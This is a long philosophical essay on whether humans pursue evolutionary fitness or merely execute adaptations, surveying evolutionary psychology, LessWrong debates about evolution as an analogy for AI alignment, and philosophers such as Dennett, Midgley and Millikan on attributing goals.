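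The taste bud also has a cause, a shape and a consequence. Its cause is many generations of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and reproduced. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that reinforce eating. Its consequence in a rich country today may be that someone eats too much chocolate, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children. Fitness is part of the cause and the consequence, but no part of the sensor corresponds to it. Yudkowsky offers no data for the chain from chocolate to fewer children, but the argument doesn't depend on it, for the reason Symons gave about sugar.

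LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if taste buds worked to maximise fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, which is good evidence that taste doesn't adjust to maximise fitness. It is weaker evidence about whole people, who sometimes eat lettuce they don't want. The argument extends to them only if we add that people diet for their health or looks and hardly ever to spread their genes. Yudkowsky claims that nobody who deliberately aimed to maximise inclusive genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is too strong, since such a person might accept one to please a potential partner, but probably few people eat cookies for that reason.

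Some readers object that the slogan sets up a false choice. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, only executed instructions, but it would be odd to conclude that it wasn't playing to win. Executing adaptations could likewise be *how* organisms maximise their expected fitness. This is a valid criticism of the slogan, because an organism that executes adaptations could also maximise fitness if one of its adaptations estimated fitness and chose actions by the estimate. Deep Blue similarly scored positions by how promising they were, so it could search for moves that led towards a win even in positions no one had seen before. The taste for sugar includes no estimate of fitness, so nothing corrects it when sugar stops helping. Evidence that organisms don't maximise fitness therefore has to come from what their mechanisms contain, not from the fact that they run on mechanisms.

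### The dispute over counting children

Turke, Irons and Alexander replied that the reproductive effects of behaviour are still evidence about design. Turke suggested that the conscious ability to imagine social scenarios evolved to cope with the novel situations that culture keeps producing. If so, people might act in ways that promote their fitness even in circumstances their ancestors never met, and counting their offspring would help show how far this ability extends.

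One of Turke's examples was Napoleon Chagnon's 1988 study of the Yanomamo, a people of the Amazon. Chagnon found that men who had killed had more children, on average, than men in the same age group who had not. Turke took this as evidence that striving for a reputation for fierceness is a *facultative* adaptation, one that operates only in certain conditions. Symons answers that Chagnon measured killing, not reputation, and neither stated nor tested a hypothesis about a psychological mechanism. Chagnon did assume that people learn from and imitate those who succeed. But Symons says that if killers had had no more children than other men, Chagnon would surely not have concluded that the human mind lacks this ability. This is a strong reply, because the study did not test the mechanism if neither result would have changed anyone's mind about it.

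Alexander, in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), makes a different claim, about the order of research. Because selection acts on a mechanism only through the behaviour it produces, a researcher must start with the behaviour, measure or infer what it does for reproduction, and only then infer the mechanism underneath. Cosmides and Tooby had themselves written something that supports this claim, that it is nearly impossible to discover how a psychological mechanism works without knowing its function. The history of the wasp research supports it too, since Hamilton predicted the wasps' sex ratios from fitness alone, decades before Shuker and West identified the main cue that *Nasonia* females use.

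He also complains that Symons, in an earlier critique, demanded attention to design without describing any design mechanism. Symons's 1990 essay partly meets this objection. In it, he proposes that men have a mechanism for preferring visible signs that a woman has recently become fertile, and that people judge the beauty of a face against an average of the faces they have seen. He calls the second idea "rough and preliminary". Both hypotheses at least identify the information the mechanism uses, unlike a correlation between killing and fatherhood.

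Symons grants that counting offspring can be useful when it helps explain design. He also grants that Darwinian anthropologists had sometimes done better social science than their conventional colleagues, because their unspoken assumptions about human nature were more accurate. He thinks Chagnon's data help show how normal violence between groups was in the conditions in which humans evolved. Tooby and Cosmides accept that documenting matches between behaviour and fitness "can be very worthwhile". They compare it to noticing that the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, which was a real discovery, but one that took plate tectonics to explain. They also accept that treating animals as fitness maximisers is useful for building models, as long as nobody takes it literally.

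On the other side, Turke agreed that the aim was to understand the mechanisms of the mind, and that behaviour in some novel environments might go "off track". Alexander's concession matters more here. He writes that the goals people seek may lie several steps away from reproduction. Someone may want status, which may go with power, which may go with wealth, which may go with access to what one needs to raise children. Reproductive success may play no part in the person's conscious motives, and they may vehemently deny seeking it.

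After these concessions, the two sides disagreed little about what is in people's heads. Neither held the intentional reading, on which people generally represent fitness and aim at it. Alexander and his allies defended something nearer to the as-if reading, and the remaining question was how closely behaviour still fits it. Alexander expected a fairly close fit. He argued that the modern human mind was shaped mainly by selection arising from dealings with other people, and that this social environment has changed less than his opponents assumed since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago. Tooby and Cosmides's account doesn't rule that out. It implies that the fit has to be checked one mechanism at a time, and that it could be good for friendship and rivalry but poor for food.

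The two research programmes never merged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Evolutionary Psychology* lists the programme of Tooby and Cosmides and human behavioural ecology as distinct approaches within one broad field. Human behavioural ecology carries on much of the older approach.

### Offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

Symons, Tooby and Cosmides base their argument for this view on how selection builds mechanisms. Writers on AI alignment have added arguments based on what people would choose if offered more fitness at the expense of something else they value.

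Nate Soares, an alignment researcher who has long worked with Yudkowsky, described two such offers in 2022. In one, a stranger says that your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and moving art is an inefficient way to promote your fitness. He offers to replace it with a module that would achieve the same results, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, by reasoning further ahead. If you worry that you would become less attractive to partners, he will adjust your attractiveness to compensate. Soares says he would refuse, and asks readers to notice whether they are judging the offer by its effect on their number of descendants.

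If most people would refuse even when they fully believed in the module, then they value beauty for itself and not as a means to fitness. But people may not be able to consider the offer on those terms. Anyone sensible, including a cautious fitness maximiser, would distrust a stranger who wanted to rebuild part of their brain. Soares allows that a psychologically small change is unlikely to raise a person's fitness dramatically, since evolution would probably have found it already, so the module would have to be a drastic alteration. Even a refusal made in full confidence would show only that the person wants something besides fitness, because someone who gave fitness some weight and beauty more would also refuse.

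In the other offer, you die now and an entity made from your atoms works as hard as those atoms allow to spread your genes. This would be close to the best possible offer for a being that wanted only inclusive fitness, but most people find it abhorrent. One objection is that people dislike dying and would refuse the same bargain for any cause. Soares anticipates this and says he would gladly accept if the entity served what he would value on full reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back before long. That expectation weakens the comparison, because it removes most of the sacrifice in the original offer.

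One can also deny that caring about something means being willing to give way to whatever would promote it best. If a father were offered a replacement who would look after his children slightly better than he does, on condition that he die tonight, he would probably say no. Nobody would infer that he doesn't care about his children, because part of what he wants is to be there. Refusing such an offer is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people purely maximise fitness, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they care about it somewhat.

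A later case avoids this difficulty, because nobody dies and the parents get something they want. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the person immune to every illness and lengthens their healthy life, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects. They expect many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and nearly everyone would accept it after some initial reluctance. If they are right, parents care about their children and not about the DNA inside them.

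How much this shows depends on whether the new machinery keeps the hereditary information in the old DNA, which the case doesn't specify. If it stores the same information and copies it to the next generation, then, as some critics have pointed out, parents who chose it would give up nothing that selection ever acted on, because selection can act on the same information in another molecule. If the treatment instead discards the old sequence, the child carries none of its mother's gene variants, and any grandchildren would add nothing to her inclusive fitness as Hamilton counted it. Parents who happily chose this second version would be showing indifference to fitness, and not just to DNA as a chemical. But they are also most likely to hesitate over this version, for instance if it meant that the grandchildren would resemble no one in the family.

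That hesitation suggests another reply, that wanting one's traits passed on may already be a way of wanting fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people may care about passing on some of their traits. But this only roughly matches wanting fitness. A grandmother who is delighted to see her father's chin on the baby would be just as glad if the baby escaped his short sight, whereas relatedness gives no extra weight to the parts of the genome that a family is proud of. She may be equally pleased if the child picks up her sense of humour by spending time with her, which need not involve any gene. Her wish is a proxy for fitness, though an unusually close one. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a handful of people may care deeply about propagating their genes. They suspect that some of these people mainly want to beat the competition, and would compete over DNA-free children if those became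 fashionable.

Other critics say that humans were close to fitness maximisers until the last few centuries, and have fallen behind only because their surroundings changed faster than selection could follow. Even if this is true, it doesn't favour the maximiser over the adaptation-executer, because the two would behave almost identically in a stable environment. They differ only when conditions change, because a creature that wanted fitness and understood the change would alter its behaviour, while one running old mechanisms would go on as before. So the critics' reply supports the as-if reading for the past, but they explain the present by mismatch, as Tooby and Cosmides do. Some critics add that selection may in time favour people with a stronger wish for descendants. That could well happen, but it is a prediction about future populations and is little evidence of what people want now.

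Imagined offers may also be weak evidence, because nobody has received one and people are often wrong about what they would do even in far less peculiar circumstances. People may recoil at the thought of being replaced because they fear death or meddling strangers, which has nothing to do with their view of fitness. This problem affects the DNA case least, because Yudkowsky and Soares support their guess about parents with a record of real choices. They say that every time a new technology has offered people more of what they like, including tasty food and sex without reproduction, people have taken it. "Every time" is an exaggeration, but we can observe people using contraception and eating ice cream without relying on intuition. The offers are more useful for clarifying what a desire for fitness would involve than for proving that people lack one.

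## Two arguments that humans have not departed from what selection favoured

Using contraception is a departure from what selection favoured only if selection favoured something that contraception prevents. LessWrong's *Evolution*, a topic page on the forum where much of this debate took place, describes evolution as having "a single clear criterion", relative reproductive fitness. Most people who say that humans have gone astray assume something similar. In 2023, two critics disputed this conclusion with incompatible arguments. Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, argued that fitness was never a target, so nobody can have missed it. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that fitness was the target and that humans have hit it better than almost any other species.

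### Breeding pale moths

Sotala asks us to imagine someone who breeds peppered moths and likes pale ones. Suppose that a single gene with a light and a dark variant affects their colour, and that each moth carries two copies. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. Other things may also affect colour, so when the breeder chooses by eye, all 36 moths with two light copies look pale enough to breed, but so do 36 of the 48 mixed ones and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. Each chosen moth then contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation.

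| | Light variant | Dark variant |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at the start | 120 | 80 |
| Share at the start | 60% | 40% |
| Copies passed on | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Share afterwards | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Fitness (copies passed on per starting copy) | 45 | 32.5 |

The average fitness of all 200 copies is 40. If the moths mate at random and the breeder applies the same rule again, the average rises to about 41.9, because more of the moths now look pale. Sotala thinks it would still be strange to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. She wanted pale moths, and the figures 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly her choices favoured one variant over the other. If she had chosen for large wings, variants for large wings would have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same when the selection comes from birds eating moths.

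This view of fitness has support outside the debate about AI. *Concepts of fitness and selection* examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be used to measure the intensity of selection. That would explain why one can state the basic theory of evolution without the word "fitness".

Sotala next argues that selection keeps changing direction. Most peppered moths in England were once light. When soot blackened the cities, dark moths became common because birds had more trouble seeing them, and when the air cleared, light moths became common again. Suppose our breeder changes her mind after one generation and applies the mirror image of her old rule, favouring dark moths. Average fitness drops at once from 41.9 to about 33.1, although no moth has changed. It then starts to rise again, this time because the population is getting darker. Saying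 that selection raised the moths' fitness would be true of both periods, but would leave out that it favoured opposite traits.

Selection can even lower average fitness while the climate and the predators stay the same. Sotala takes an example from a textbook, in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. A trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, but while trees are rare, the extra light, water and nutrients more than make up for this, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and still have to maintain their trunks, so they bear less fruit than the bushes did.

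In another example, selection runs in a cycle. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote kill off their competitors. Once only immune bacteria remain, making the toxin wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. These have no defence against the toxin, so bacteria that make both can take over again.

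Sotala concludes that we should compare people with the particular traits that selection favoured in their ancestors. These include the desires to have sex, have children and look after them, as well as sexual jealousy and much that has little to do with babies. Desire for sex was never enough on its own, because a newborn dies unless somebody wants to keep it alive. Infanticide among some foragers suggests that people weighed children against other things long before modern contraception. He thinks people today have the same desires and weigh them in the same flexible way, which leads to larger families in some circumstances and smaller ones in others. On this view, a couple who stop at one child because they also want interesting work are weighing their desires as their ancestors did.

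One reader wondered how such a claim could ever be false, since nobody should be surprised that people have two eyeballs if evolution selected them to have two. The claim does have some content, because a trait can fail to develop in new surroundings. Many people who inherit ordinary eyes grow up short-sighted, and parental love might have weakened in cities in a similar way, though it evidently has not. But this standard is easy to meet, since the noddy that feeds a stranger's chick and the person who eats too much sugar have also kept the traits that selection gave them. Sotala is right that people have kept their inherited motives, but his opponents objected that those motives no longer have the same effect on reproduction.

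### What stays constant when the traits change

An alignment researcher who writes as leogao accepted most of Sotala's facts but objected that selection doesn't pick traits at random. Dark moths became common in sooty cities *because* they survived and reproduced better. Survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured light moths, then dark, then light again, while a description that mentions only colour doesn't explain the switches.

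On leogao's account, the comparison with a breeder is misleading because causation runs the other way in her case. She chooses a colour first, then arranges for moths of that colour to have more offspring. In nature, the favoured colour depends on the surroundings. If pale moths became sterile, a breeder who wanted pale moths would keep picking them, though they would produce no offspring. Natural selection would immediately stop favouring them, however well hidden they were from birds. So colour is a target for the breeder but not for natural selection, which always favours whatever reproduces more than its rivals.

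They also argued about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. leogao pointed out that a tactic can win against weak opponents early in training and stop working once they learn to answer it, yet winning remains the criterion throughout. Sotala replied that the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. This comparison seems wrong, because making the toxin is a tactic. For the bacteria, winning means leaving a larger share of descendants, and that criterion stayed the same when the toxin stopped helping.

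Sotala's better point is that training shaped AlphaGo differently from how selection shaped humans. Every reward pushes AlphaGo towards positions from which it wins. Human ancestors acquired separate motives, some closely tied to having surviving offspring and others, such as the wish to make great art, only distantly. So although the selection criterion was constant, selection need not have built a single motive that matched it.

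In the same exchange, Sotala distinguished two arguments that he thought people often confuse. The weak form is the adaptation-executer view, that a behaviour which evolved because it raised fitness carries on when it no longer does. Sotala accepts this. The strong form is that selection made humans for fitness and they now do things completely divorced from it, so we should expect anything produced by a similar process to end up unrecognisably far from what it was selected for. Sotala rejects this because most people still want children and put great effort into raising them.

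leogao replied that the weak form was the only one the argument needed. Some motives, such as breathing, nearly fix what an animal does. Others, such as curiosity, altruism or the fear of death, leave it to the individual to work out how to act on them, so the same motive can produce entirely new behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, and then people wiped out smallpox by making vaccines and organising international campaigns. An observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a new drive.

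Sotala answered that people from the distant past would have understood the motive at once, since they too hated disease and lost relatives to it, and that they might have cheered the doctors as heroes. This is a fair reply to the claim that human values have become alien to those of our ancestors. It is weaker against leogao, whose claim was about actions and their effects, because a motive can stay familiar while its effect on reproduction changes a great deal.

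### Human numbers as the score

Cannell accepts fitness as a target. The "sharp left turn" in his title is Soares's phrase for a point when a mind's abilities improve suddenly and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Cannell thinks human evolution, the supposed precedent for this, is instead a precedent for success. He measures fitness by something like the number of copies of the genes that define a species. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts the human score at more than 10,000. He thinks it doesn't matter that few people think about fitness, because "all that matters is the score", and he suspects that minds built to calculate fitness would have done worse.

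In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre, Cannell put the argument more formally. *B* stands for the goals that human brains pursue, and *E* for the fitness of the species. People have been reshaping the world according to *B* for about 10,000 years. If *B* and *E* conflicted badly, the result should score poorly on *E*, but it scores extremely well. So whatever difference there is between them must have had little effect so far.

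Cannell also describes what failure would have looked like. Many species would have become intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and archaeologists would be finding ruins such as the cities of prehistoric elephants. They have found no such ruins, but this is weak evidence, because finding none is just as likely if such intelligence hardly ever evolves. Humans are the only known species to have evolved it, and we don't yet know whether they will die out in this way.

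Humans are numerous for large mammals. *The Selfish Machine* reports that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of total mammal mass. But the livestock are a problem for Cannell's argument. One of his supporters suggested total body mass as a measure of success, and conceded that cattle then beat humans because people breed them for food. Cows' motives have little to do with how many cows there are, so a high score may reveal nothing about what a creature is trying to do. The ranking also depends on what one counts. Bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life than humans do, as the discussion of *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) points out.

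### A gene that spreads and ruins its species

TekhneMakre's main objection was that Cannell used the wrong measure of success, because selection raises a variant's *share* of the gene pool, not its numbers. A hypothetical gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy slightly lowers the reproduction of every member of the species. Gene B does the reverse, so its carriers reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but each copy slightly raises everyone's reproduction.

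Suppose each individual has one parent and leaves 1.2 offspring on average when neither gene is present. Carrying A adds 0.1 to the carrier's average, but A also lowers everyone's average by up to 0.5, in proportion to how common it is. Carrying B lowers the carrier's average by 0.1, but B raises everyone's average by up to 0.5 in the same way.

| Population | Offspring of carriers | Offspring of non-carriers |
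|---|---|---|
| A very rare | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Half carry A | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Nearly all carry A | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B very rare | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Half carry B | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Nearly all carry B | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Carriers of A are always 0.1 ahead, so A spreads until everyone has it, and the population then shrinks by a fifth each generation. Carriers of B are always 0.1 behind, so B disappears, even though a species in which everyone carried it would grow by 60 per cent each generation. If selection raised gene numbers, B should have spread.

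Another reader objected that share can't be the right measure, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while reaching a share of 100 per cent would get a perfect score. Everyone would call that an evolutionary failure. But it is a failure only by a human standard. Selection has no foresight, so a variant that outreproduces its rivals will spread even if its success eventually kills off the species.

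Cannell replied to the example that A might fail in the long run, because selection among groups and species would weed it out. He cited organisms' defences against *transposons*, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome at the body's expense. Selection among groups may well occur, but TekhneMakre answered that by far most of the selection that shaped humans took place among variants within one gene pool. The transposon defences are not evidence against this, because a variant that suppresses a harmful transposon makes its own carriers healthier and so can spread without any competition between species.

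Cannell dismissed disputes about the exact measure as nitpicking, arguing that humans succeed by any reasonable one. But whether his evidence is relevant depends on the measure. Selection within a species is measured by the shares of rival variants, which always add up to 100 per cent, so the size of the human population is not evidence of success by that measure.

Cannell's position also conflicts with Sotala's. Suppose that humanity dwindled to a few hundred people who loved their children as much as people ever have, but rarely chose to have any. Sotala could say that they had kept the motives selection gave them, while Cannell would have to call them a failure. Now suppose instead that machines raised 20 billion people who had no interest in sex, children or family. Cannell would have to call this a great success, even though Sotala would see a complete departure from what selection favoured.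 Anyone who quotes both writers against the usual story has to decide which of these futures would match what selection favoured.

### Failing a criterion and betraying an agent

Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagreed about whether an individual's failure to reproduce matters. Cannell said it is irrelevant, because in many species only a small fraction of individuals ever reproduce, and selection works by discarding the rest. TekhneMakre replied that the reason for the failure matters. A stag that fights for mates and loses was trying to reproduce. But many people who have no children, or have two, could obviously have had more if they had been trying to, which shows that they wanted other things.

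TekhneMakre added that the size of the human population is poor evidence of what people want, because food, security and technology help more people survive but are also useful for almost any purpose. A species that cared only about music would still want good harvests. To learn what people want, one should look at what they do with wealth and power, which TekhneMakre expects will eventually serve fitness poorly. Cannell objected that only the past counts as evidence, so a predicted collapse can't show that humans have departed from what selection favoured. He is right about the collapse, but we can already observe what people say they want and what they do when they have a choice.

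By the end, TekhneMakre had given up part of the original claim. Evolution does not plan or have any view of how the long-run future should go, so it makes little sense to say that humans have defied its wishes. A computer program that searches for chip layouts with short delays is similar. It narrows down the possibilities very effectively, yet it has no preferences about the rest of the world. TekhneMakre therefore distinguished two relations:

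- *Selection-misalignment* occurs when a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another.
- *Values-misalignment* occurs when one agent makes a second agent, which then tramples on the first one's goals.

Evolution has no values, so humans can't be values-misaligned with it, though they could be selection-misaligned. This distinction removes the suggestion that people have let evolution down, but one can still ask whether they pursue what determined which of their ancestors' genes were kept. Cannell maintained that evolution is an optimiser in a valid general sense, which TekhneMakre had not denied.

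### Does selection favour whatever persists?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, offered a broader version of the optimistic view in 2024. She suggested that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes that help bodies reproduce, memorable ideas, easily copied tools, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. If humans were selected for existence, they may be doing astonishingly well. They might spread to other galaxies, even though their urges suited life 200,000 years ago. Grace allowed that they might also destroy themselves, and that creatures obsessed with the survival of their species would probably do better.

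Her critics replied that this revives the idea of selection for the good of the group. Gene A, for example, spreads while making the whole species less likely to exist. They also pointed out that surviving and gaining territory help with nearly any goal, so a species could do both without having inherited a concern for existence. A more basic problem is that almost anything counts as a success if the standard is existence. One reader remarked that every process ends in a cold, dead universe, which is extremely persistent. Rocks are at the bottoms of mountains because they roll downhill, and if they count as successes, then we can't infer what a thing pursues from its success.

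The imagined treatment that replaces a person's DNA raises a similar question. All the genes that selection rewarded in the past were made of DNA, so one could say that it rewarded either copies of DNA or copies of hereditary information in any material. The treatment would be a disaster for fitness under the first rule, but would lose nothing under the second if the replacement kept the information. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* noted that both rules fit the past perfectly, as do infinitely many others, such as one that also counts copies inside accurate computer simulations. We cannot determine from what selection rewarded in the past how to extend the criterion to cases that never arose. Grace's extension to existence in general and a strict insistence on DNA are two choices among many.

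The ambiguity does not affect every case. A person who has no children, helps no relatives and leaves all their money to charity has departed from what selection favoured under every rule that describes past selection among genes.

### Traits and molecules

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by a writer who uses the name peralice, defends one way of extending the criterion. "Gene" has two meanings. A *molecular gene* is a DNA sequence that a cell copies into a working RNA molecule. A *Mendelian gene* is a unit of heredity, whatever it is made of. peralice argues that selection works on units of heredity. If it favoured molecules as such, organisms should stuff their cells with spare copies of the genome, which would take few resources. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei, along with the DNA inside. Extra DNA that never reaches a new individual does not increase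 fitness.

This is a good argument, except that transposons and viruses can spread as molecules without giving their hosts any useful trait, as peralice mentions in a footnote. For ordinary genes, the argument undermines some of the thought experiments meant to show indifference to fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would protest if your children were going to "transition to silicon", and whether you really care that they have genomes. As with the DNA treatment, a parent who didn't mind might still care about fitness if the children kept the same hereditary information.

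peralice then goes further. Yudkowsky and Soares had written in their companion to *If Anyone Builds It* that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes. peralice replies that passing on traits "is precisely what propagating one's genes is". Most people want there to be many people in future who resemble them in body and mind. So, the essay concludes, most people do want their genes spread, even if they don't want to maximise their fitness.

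The conclusion doesn't follow, because selection depends on differences between people, and the resemblance most of us hope for is one that all humans share. Suppose a woman has a gene variant that one person in a hundred carries, and she hopes that humanity will still be flourishing in a million years. Her hope comes true just as fully if the variant disappears as if everyone has it. She wants something good for humans in general, and helping everyone equally favours no variant over another. To want her genes to spread in the sense that matters to selection, she would have to want them to become more common relative to other people's. TekhneMakre reports revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up entirely of TekhneMakre's copies, and few people would find a world of their own copies attractive.

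"Trait" is also a broader term than "heritable trait", since a child can pick up a grandmother's sense of humour without inheriting any gene for it.

The argument works better for the narrower wish to have a biological child who takes after oneself. Such a child usually does carry the parent's variants into the next generation, whatever the parent knows about genetics. Some parents plainly are delighted to see themselves in their children, so one reply to *The Evolution Argument Sucks* seems too sweeping when it says that people don't value copying their traits for its own sake and care about very many other things instead. But the delight seldom grows with the number of copies. A father who is thrilled that his daughter has his laugh doesn't usually conclude that he should have had nine more children, as he would if he wanted to spread the genes behind it and could afford to raise a larger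 family.

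## Whether a creature can have a goal it does not represent

Few people who say that evolution "optimises", or that a wasp "wants" more daughters, use these words quite as they would for a person. Some of these uses are figurative and some may be literal, and it is easy to slip from one to the other. Philosophers argued over this in 1979 with the word "selfish".

### Can a gene be selfish?

Richard Dawkins's book *The Selfish Gene* (1976) explained animal behaviour, including animals' kindness to their relatives, as the result of competition among genes. The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling*, objected that genes can't be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". She knew that Dawkins sometimes called the word a metaphor, but thought his argument depended on its literal sense. On her account, a scientific model is a metaphor with the misleading parts removed. For example, "mechanism"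 once implied an inventor, and biologists who use the word now have to leave the inventor out of their explanations. The part of "selfish" to remove is the motive, and without it the word implies nothing about whether people are selfish.

Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that he had never used "selfish" to describe a motive. He had defined selfish behaviour by its effects, as behaviour that improves the actor's chances of survival at another's expense, and altruistic behaviour as the opposite. By this definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so cast less shade on nearby saplings. Physicists similarly use "charm" as a technical term for a property of some particles, without meaning that the particles are charming.

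Dawkins made the same point about calculation. Some large fish let smaller cleaner fish pick parasites from inside their mouths, then let them leave, although a cleaner is about the size of their usual prey. Cleaners stay in one place and the large fish return there, so a fish that spares its cleaner can use it again. A biologist calculates the benefit of sparing the cleaner, but selection can favour the behaviour even if the large fish remembers and calculates nothing.

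Dawkins was right about what he had written. *The Selfish Gene* contains the definition, and as *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* points out, it would be bizarre to think that genes have emotions. Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for her tone but kept her basic objections. One of them, which doesn't depend on misreading Dawkins, is that people credit individual creatures with "the motives which seem needed in an imaginary being who might actually understand" natural selection and approve of it. A robin that chases an intruder out of its territory wants the place clear and isn't planning for the intruder to starve.

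We can define an animal's goal as whatever it behaves as if it were maximising, and under that definition a fig wasp's goal may well be inclusive fitness. But we can't then infer that the wasp would use a new way of increasing its fitness if one appeared, because that inference relies on the ordinary meaning of "goal", which the definition left out.

Midgley also denied that fitness could be the aim of selection, because having as many surviving relatives as possible is the same thing as being selected. She defined fitness more loosely than Hamilton did, but she noticed a real difficulty in choosing when to measure it. Webbed feet that are useless to an animal may help its descendants when the valley floods long after its death. Similarly, someone in business who wants the most profit within six months will act differently from someone who wants the most over a lifetime. Anyone who says that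 a bird's goal is fitness therefore has to say when to count its surviving relatives, which isn't necessary if its goal is to fill its chicks' mouths.

### Goals that predict behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposes a test for whether something has beliefs and desires. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett calls this adopting the *intentional stance*. He holds that if this method reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and nothing more is required.

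Not everything qualifies as having beliefs and desires on Dennett's account. He excludes the lectern he was speaking from, although it behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world. We already knew that it would stay put, so the "desire" predicts nothing new. A thermostat barely qualifies. We can say that it wants the room warmer and believes that the boiler will help, but the same device connected to different equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As we gave it eyes to notice shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for cheap fuel, it would fit fewer other jobs, and the claim that its beliefs were about heat would become more definite.

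On this account a creature can have a goal without separately representing it, but it doesn't follow that parents have the goal of fitness. Dennett says the basic desires we attribute to people include survival, food, comfort and procreation, and he counts a belief as real when it appears in the most predictive interpretation of the believer. Applied to desires, the same standard supports saying that a mother wants her child to be well, rather than that she wants inclusive fitness. The first desire predicts that she will call a doctor when the child has a fever, even if the child is adopted. A desire for inclusive fitness doesn't predict the adoptive mother's call, and it wrongly predicts that men will compete to donate sperm. For the fig wasps, fitness is the best predictor until someone finds the cue they respond to.

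In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, another philosopher, Jonathan Bennett, wanted a stricter condition for taking goals literally. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals. A purely physiological description is unlikely to reveal anything common to these episodes but absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour. The concept of getting food unites them and lets us predict further episodes. A thermostat gives us no such reason to talk of goals, because an engineer can describe the one mechanism behind everything it does.

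Courting, feeding a baby and running from a snake have little in common physically, but "things that raise fitness" covers all three. Bennett's condition also requires the unifying concept to help us predict new cases. "Getting food" does this, because it leads us to expect that a hungry animal will try an unfamiliar fruit. But if we apply "raising fitness" to people, we would expect the rich to have enormous families, and most don't.

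In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) doubts that any such condition can separate real goals from apparent ones. Theorists can disagree about whether a creature has a unifying concept or only a collection of separate reflexes, and even humans only approximate an ideal agent. He thinks the difference between a system that has a goal and one that merely behaves as if it did is a matter of degree.

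Dennett accounts for fitness separately, using what he calls *free-floating rationales*. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that the other chicks would compete for its foster parents' attention, but neither the cuckoo nor natural selection represents this reason. Dennett compares such a reason to an asteroid's centre of gravity, which existed before any physicist thought of it. The term may add nothing to the usual account of why the behaviour evolved, which is one objection to it, but it lets us say that there is a reason for a parent's love without attributing that reason to the parent.

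Dennett illustrates the relation between the two kinds of reason with an imaginary robot, whose owner builds it to protect him while he sleeps for centuries. The robot has to make its own plans, and another robot might talk it into a project that does the owner no good. Dennett thinks we relate to our genes as the robot relates to its owner. Preserving our genes is the reason we exist, but we can ignore it and find other things to live for. In *Postscript, 1994*, he was surprised that philosophers dismissed the comparison, since nobody disputes that bodies come from a process that tracks the "interests" of genes. The comparison concerns where our goals came from, which doesn't determine what we care about now.

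### What the frog is after

Ruth Millikan uses history to determine what a state is about. The *proper function* of a thing is, roughly, what earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. On her account, function depends on this history and not just on what the thing can do now, so a diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping.

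She extends this to signals in the brain by asking how the rest of the animal uses them. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the approach with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would be appropriate. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree saves a monkey from a leopard.

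The standard hard case is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it and will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses it one. On Millikan's approach, the signal from the frog's eye means something like "food there", because snapping and swallowing helped ancestral frogs only when the thing was food. The signal is therefore false when the frog snaps at a pellet. If the signal meant only "small dark moving thing", the frog would have made no mistake.

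Food gave ancestral frogs energy, which helped them mate, and mating produced tadpoles. Selection kept the snapping mechanism because of this whole sequence. Anyone asking about the frog's goals therefore has to explain why its hunger is a desire for food and not for tadpoles or inclusive fitness.

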